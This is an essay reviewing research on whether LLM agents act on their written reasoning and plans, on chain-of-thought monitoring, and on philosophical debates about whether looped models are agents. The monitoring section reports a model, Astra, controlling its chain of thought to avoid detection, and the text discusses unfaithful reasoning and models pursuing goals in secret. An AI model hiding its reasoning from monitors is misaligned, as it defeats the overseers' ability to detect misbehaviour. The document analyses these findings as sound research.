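An agent can depart from its written reasoning when it states a decision, or from that decision when it acts. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two failures in a poker simulator. The agents wrote their reasoning, stated a decision on a labelled line, then sent an action to the game. The decision and the action disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang had a program guess the decision from the free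 text instead, the apparent disagreement for Claude and Gemini rose to 22–26%, largely because the text also mentioned moves the agent later rejected.

The link between reasoning and decision was weaker. In one hand, Claude estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It had just restated its rule, which was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points, but it only matched the bet, writing that its hand had "marginal strength". Claude departed from its rule in this way 218 times, and 99.5% of those moves were more cautious than the rule required. Telling Claude to apply the rule mechanically cut such departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

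The text in that hand did mention the consideration that outweighed the rule. A reader would have predicted the wrong move from the rule alone but could have understood the actual move by reading the whole text.

In poker, the stated decision came directly before the action, but a plan has to guide an agent for much longer. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had models write a plan and then gave it to a ReAct agent running on the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. Across three models and four benchmarks, agents followed between 12% and 68% of their plans. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B.

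| Benchmark | Plans with fewer than 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | 65.9% | 59.1% | 18.4% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 62.4% | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 47.9% | 22.3% | 5.9% |
| ALFWorld (household game) | 66.7% | 36.5% | 1.2% |

The p^n formula for multi-step tasks accounts for some of this decline, since doubling the length of a plan squares the chance of keeping to all of it. On Mind2Web, squaring the 31.5% rate for shorter plans gives 9.9%, close to the 8.6% for plans about twice as long. The SWE-bench results also fit the formula, but on WebArena and ALFWorld the agent kept to long plans less often than the formula predicts.

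An agent can sensibly depart from its plan as it learns more. But when Oota and colleagues had the scaffold enforce a planning method in code, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. The best method on ALFWorld tries several plans and keeps the most promising attempt, so some of the ALFWorld gain may come from choosing among attempts.

A written plan is weak evidence of what an agent will do ten steps later, and weak evidence that the agent can plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked agents' plans and actions against an exact model of each task and found little evidence that prompting methods or scaffolds make agents competent at planning.

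### Text that a later call has to read

Within one call, a model can ignore its own explanation, because it still has the question and everything it has computed internally. A fresh call has only its prompt. If the prompt contains a goal g, a note m from an earlier call and new observations o, the model chooses its next action a with probability

π(a | g, m, o)

What the earlier call worked out can affect this choice only through the note or through changes to the world that show up in the observations. This gives the note a firmer causal role than a passing explanation. The wrong student in METR's 2023 study and BabyAGI's mismatched temperatures both came from prompts that left out information that an earlier call had.

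*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) provides some experimental support. It compared ordinary chain of thought with factored decomposition, in which the model answers sub-questions in separate contexts and then combines the results. Corrupting the text changed the final answer more often with factored decomposition, where the model had fewer ways to get around the error.

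Some scaffolds weaken this effect by carrying over more than readable notes. Codex, for example, returns the model's earlier reasoning to it, partly in encrypted form. A model can also read a note and fail to follow it, as Oota and colleagues' agents did with their plans. Even a false note can have an effect. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store unfaithful reasoning in memory and pass it on. A later call may then treat an invented justification as a fact.

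### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers now check agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Even an incomplete chain of thought can be useful for this if it reveals enough of the behaviour in question. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI's findings come largely from tests that instructed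 the model to avoid detection, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This matches METR's argument, but the more a model can work out before it writes anything, the fewer tasks force it to show its steps. Forkast links the less readable text to recurrent depth, the technique that Astra reportedly uses to do more of its work outside the written sequence. OpenAI does not name a cause in its overview and is still investigating. It monitors full records of what agents do as well as their chains of thought, and it says developers also need ways to check models without relying on the written reasoning.

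## Is a model in a loop an agent?

AutoGPT is an agent in the loose sense engineers use, which arguably also covers a thermostat. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) use a similarly broad notion of agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which a system can have more or less of. Philosophers who dispute whether a looped model is an agent usually have a more demanding sense in mind, such as one that requires acting on beliefs and desires.

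### Goals and beliefs in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some looped models are agents. They focus on language agents, which are language models inside programs that let them observe, remember and plan. They list AutoGPT and BabyAGI as possible examples but rely mostly on Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023.

Each character in Smallville starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the character observes in a "memory stream", a growing file of sentences. GPT-3.5 rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One character's starting text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and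 worked their answers into the plan.

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if it has states that represent how things are, or how they should be, and if these states jointly guide its actions in the way beliefs and desires do.
2. A language agent stores sentences about its surroundings and its goals.
3. The program feeds these sentences to the model when it plans, so they jointly guide what the agent does.
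4. Language agents therefore have beliefs and desires, and people can explain their actions in the ordinary way, by what they want and believe.

The argument for agency also requires the premise that a system acting on stable desires is an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mostly leave this premise implicit, but they doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to qualify.

The program matters because storing a sentence in a file is not enough to make it a desire. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), by the same two philosophers, explains that a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of the role the architecture gives it.

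Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check the argument against several theories of mind. For Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Daniel Dennett counts anything as a believer if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Jerry Fodor's conditions are stricter. Beliefs must be capable of being true or false, and desires of being fulfilled or not. Both must cause things, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents meet even Fodor's conditions.

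On some theories, a language agent may lack desires or full beliefs. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, a system without experiences has no desires. On Eric Schwitzgebel's theory, belief partly consists of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an unconscious language agent would be a borderline believer. If psychologists have to study human brains to find out what a belief is, a program built so differently may have no beliefs.

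Measurement can also partly settle whether an agent meets Fodor's last condition. People who form a plan and are able to carry it out usually do so, at least roughly, but Oota and colleagues' agents often departed from theirs. People break plans too, so this does not refute the argument, but the answer can vary from one agent to another. A belief-desire explanation fits the Smallville party well but fits BabyAGI's weather report poorly, since the model had stored a claim to have gathered data without observing any weather.

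### A voice inside a larger system

Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, thinks it is too much to expect a language model to be an agent by itself. A model trained only on text has absorbed the words of millions of people with different outlooks, which makes it an "agent smoothie". It has no lasting memories of its own, no consistent goals and no single point of view. He suggests using it as one component of a larger system, where it would do what inner speech does for a person.

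The idea goes back to a disagreement between two developmental psychologists. Jean Piaget noticed that young children talk to themselves and thought this was an immature attempt at conversation that they outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought the habit was useful and that people never really stop doing it. A child learning to tie a shoelace may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the order of the movements. Later the child whispers the rhyme, and eventually says it only inwardly. In Vygotsky's view, people first learn language from others and then use it to manage themselves.

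Buckner borrows the philosopher Andy Clark's list of what this tool can do. Most of the items have a counterpart in an agent loop.

| What language does for a person | Counterpart in an agent loop |
|---|---|
| Extends memory | Notes in a file that later calls read |
| Reduces a scene to the features that matter | A vision program's report that a yellow block is in a blue bowl |
| Coordinates plans | A to-do list that the model revises |
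| Passes solutions from one person to another | A page of instructions from a successful attempt |
| Directs attention to the next step | A ReAct thought that names the missing fact |
| Provides material to rework | A draft or calculation in a scratchpad |

The benefits can be large. Buckner cites Tree of Thoughts, a system in which GPT-4 writes several possible next steps, rates them and searches through the combinations. It solved 74% of puzzles that require making 24 from four given numbers, while GPT-4 alone solved 7.3%.

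The developmental part of Vygotsky's account applies less well to these systems. In a child, self-directed speech helps train attention, movement and self-control over several years. AutoGPT has hardly anything for the speech to train, because the model's weights stay fixed and the other components are mostly a text file, a search function and a list of commands. Google's inner monologue robot comes closer to Buckner's proposal because it had separate programs for seeing, moving and checking success, but these did not develop through the monologue either. Human inner speech is also an imagined sound, tied to a body and to emotions that the model lacks.

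The Foundation for American Innovation's *Thinking Out Loud, or Talking in Your Head?* (2023), published two weeks after AutoGPT, went further than Buckner and suggested that slow, deliberate thinking in people may simply be internalised language. Buckner casts doubt on this by noting that some people report almost no inner speech. In a study by Nedergaard and Lupyan, these people did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words but were not clearly worse at switching between tasks. They are plainly agents, so agency does not require an inner monologue, and it would therefore be odd if adding one were enough to create an agent.

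### A character that acts

On the simulation view, a model can produce an agent in text without being that agent, much as the laws of physics can produce agents in the world. The pseudonymous writer janus set out this view in "Simulators", a September 2022 essay, and argued that GPT fits none of the kinds of AI that earlier safety researchers had debated, as Scott Alexander explains in *Janus Simulators*. The forum discussion *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes a writer who wants a word for something that role-plays "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

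In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the game of 20 questions to illustrate how a chatbot takes on a character. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the user gives up and asks for the object several times, it may name a different one each time. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the chatbot's personality. The model continues the text in a way that suits a range of possible characters, rather than settling on one at the start, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

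They conclude that a chatbot acts but does not act "for itself". The character may appear to have goals, but the model that produces it has none, not even simulated ones. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, adds that the model does not know which participant in the conversation it is. A human chess player would be confused if someone turned the board round mid-game, but a chess engine would play on for the other side.

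An agent loop removes some of this looseness. Shanahan and colleagues note that if the chatbot wrote its chosen object in a hidden inner monologue, it would give the same answer when asked again. A scaffold records goals and plans in the same way. Once the file contains "write a story about flowers", every later call to the model starts with that goal.

Tools raise a harder problem for the simulation view. If a character in a story empties a bank account, nobody loses money, but a scaffold can carry out a character's command on a real account. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does then looks "a little moot". The difference doesn't matter to the victim, but it can still matter to anyone trying to predict the system, because a conversation that drifts towards science fiction might lead the model to switch from playing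 a helpful assistant to playing a rogue computer. A person with a settled goal would be unlikely to drop it for that reason.

Whether the character could itself be an agent depends partly on whether the model producing it has beliefs and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that a puppet has beliefs, however lifelike it is, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They say the same of a character when a novelist works out what such a person would do next. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that the model has no beliefs or goals, there is no puppeteer, and a character produced by a looped model passes this test. But *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, argues that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations. If those representations included beliefs about what the character should do next, the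 model would be more like the novelist, and evidence that the model has a mind would count against the looped system having a separate one.

The simulation view was also designed for base models. Shanahan and colleagues say further training may make the model harder to distinguish from its characters. The coding agents of 2026 run on models that developers have rewarded for finishing tasks, and the resulting habits are in the weights whatever character the prompt describes. The view therefore seems to describe GPT-3 better than it describes these agents.

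David Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the thing a user talks to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies it with a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than with the model or the hardware. On this view, two AutoGPT runs on GPT-4 would be two quasi-agents. Ralph is harder to count because each session starts with an empty conversation while the project files persist. It could be a series of short-lived quasi-agents or a single one that continues through the files.

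### Who does the thinking?

In forum debates about AutoGPT, some people objected that the real thinking happens in whatever picks the next word, and that the monologue is only a report of it. They compared this to human inner speech, which may be a compressed translation of thoughts that do not need words.

One reply to the objection is that a Turing machine's tape does not compute anything either, but the machine needs it. How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the task. Transformer theory supports the reply for long calculations such as the five-cup task, but the objection is often right for easy decisions, since a model may settle on a choice before it writes any reasoning.

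In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent's stored goals and plans can explain what it does even if the model is opaque. They compare this to how people explain each other's actions by their reasons, although a person's plans depend on neurons that nobody can interpret.

This works only if the stored text is a good guide to the agent's decisions, and they were too confident that it is. They set aside Turpin and colleagues' evidence of unfaithful reasoning partly because they could not reproduce it with GPT-4, but later studies found that reasoning models failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. They also argued that a model with goals of its own could not easily pursue them in secret, because it isn't told that its outputs control an agent and anything it stored for later would be readable. Neither point describes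 current practice well, since AutoGPT's prompt listed the commands the model could run, and Codex returns some of the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form.

### No body, no stakes, no goals of its own

Philosophers in the enactive tradition, who see thinking as something living bodies do, argue that a language model lacks what makes a speaker an agent. It has no body, takes no real part in a shared life, and is not precarious, meaning it does not have to keep itself going in order to exist.

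Connecting a model to a robot answers only part of this objection. The kitchen robot of 2022 could drop a cup, but failing a task did not threaten its survival the way hunger threatens an animal's. A body would not settle the simulation question either. In a later paper, Shanahan considers future robots that role-play human-like behaviour, possibly as a range of characters at once.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address stakes by appealing to a popular theory of wellbeing, on which a life goes well to the extent that desires are satisfied. Anything with desires then has something to gain or lose, even if it feels nothing. But this assumes that the stored goals are desires, so it won't persuade someone who thinks a desire requires stakes in the first place. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to do something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only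 attraction counts for wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. This is a thin notion of attraction, which many language agents would easily satisfy.

Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that welfare requires sentience. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more cautious than either side, and claims only that existing technology can produce key properties of systems with wellbeing. Even if Veit is right, language agents could still be agents, because a system might pursue goals without being better or worse off for reaching them.

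The objection about goals is that AutoGPT gets them from its user. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes that an agent is a system that things can be "up to". In an AutoGPT run, the search terms, the order of the steps and when to stop are up to the model, at least if the user approves them, but the main goal is not. Employees are in a similar position at work, although they chose the job and can leave it.

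Buckner describes a system that does invent goals. Colas and colleagues put it in a text-based kitchen, where one component described what the agent had achieved, another combined these achievements into new goals, and a third supplied the rewards. Its goals included cooking two orange ingredients and using all three types of potato in one dish. Its designers built it to do this, but evolution and upbringing shape people's goals too, so an outside origin alone cannot disqualify a goal.

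The Smallville party is a weaker example. Buckner presents it as a goal that arose spontaneously among the characters, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that the goal was in one character's starting text. The party shows that characters can pursue a goal and get others to join in, but not that they can choose one.

### Editing the goal

Suppose an AutoGPT run has spent ten cycles on a story about flowers, and someone changes the stored goal to a story about trains. The next prompt begins with the new goal but still contains the old research. Buckner mentions a real version of this in Smallville, where users could give a character a new goal by writing into the private prompt that served as its inner voice.

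If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, the edit replaces a desire. The agent should drop the flower research, search for something about trains and revise its plan, while still using what it knows about writing stories and saving files.

Buckner's proposal predicts that the new sentence will redirect the rest of the system, but how far depends on what else the system contains. A system with trained skills and lasting memories might partly keep to its old course. An instant and complete switch would not impress Buckner. He points out that if someone replaces an angry emoji in a chatbot's reply with a happy one, the model continues as if it had enjoyed a joke, and he takes this as a sign that it had no stable attitude to begin with. So a complete switch would best fit the belief-desire account, but it could also suggest that the system has no lasting desires.

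The simulation view predicts a similar switch for a different reason. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the text in a model's context constrains the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author, and the model continues the text as that author would. The new goal suggests an author who writes train stories. But the ten earlier cycles also suggest an author who has been writing about flowers, and who might ask why the assignment has changed or combine the two subjects.

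If the agent's behaviour changed after the edit, that would show that the stored sentence helps to cause what the agent does. This is stronger evidence than watching the agent act on the sentence, because the two could match without one causing the other. The change would not show that the sentence is a desire, since turning a thermostat's dial also changes what the thermostat does. If the agent carried on with flowers, the old history might have outweighed the new goal, or the model might have been following a habit from training.

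Other edits separate the positions better.

| Edit | If stored sentences work as beliefs and desires | If the model continues a character |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the goal but keep its meaning | No real change | A change is possible if the new wording suggests a different sort of writer |
| Keep the goal but rename Story-GPT "Lazy-GPT" | Little change, unless the name counts as a belief about itself | Shorter or more careless work |
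| Keep the goal but add a false note that web search is broken | Another way to reach the same goal | Another way to reach the same goal, since a sensible character would look for one |

The belief-desire explanation would gain support if an agent kept to its goal under many changes of name and wording, and found new means when old ones failed. If small changes of tone regularly diverted it from that goal, the simulation view would explain more. However, neither position makes completely firm predictions, and people's work also changes with what others call them.

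### What is fact and what is definition

Experiments can settle much of this by showing whether stored text affects an agent's actions, how well the agent keeps to a goal when circumstances change, and whether training gives a model tendencies that persist across characters. The answers will differ between systems. Language agents are a diverse class, and the philosophical claims about them depend on their particular features, as noted in teaching slides from Sorbonne Université. Whether any of these systems has experiences is presumably also a matter of fact, but editing an agent's memory file would not reveal the answer.

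People who agree on all the experimental results could still disagree about whether a model in a loop is an agent, because they define "agent" differently. In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that these systems are not normal agents because memory and tools do not eliminate the model's hallucinations, unpredictability and vulnerability to manipulation. Under Chai and Railton's broad notion, they would still be agents to some degree. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold that requires, among other things, an adaptive repertoire of actions. AutoGPT might not meet it because its list of commands is fixed. Voyager is more likely to meet it because it plays Minecraft by writing programs and saves the ones that work for later use.

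Which definition of "agent" is useful depends on the decision. The engineer's loose sense is enough for deciding how to limit what an AutoGPT run can do with a bank account. It doesn't help in deciding whether deleting the run would be wrong, because that requires asking whether the run's goals matter to it.
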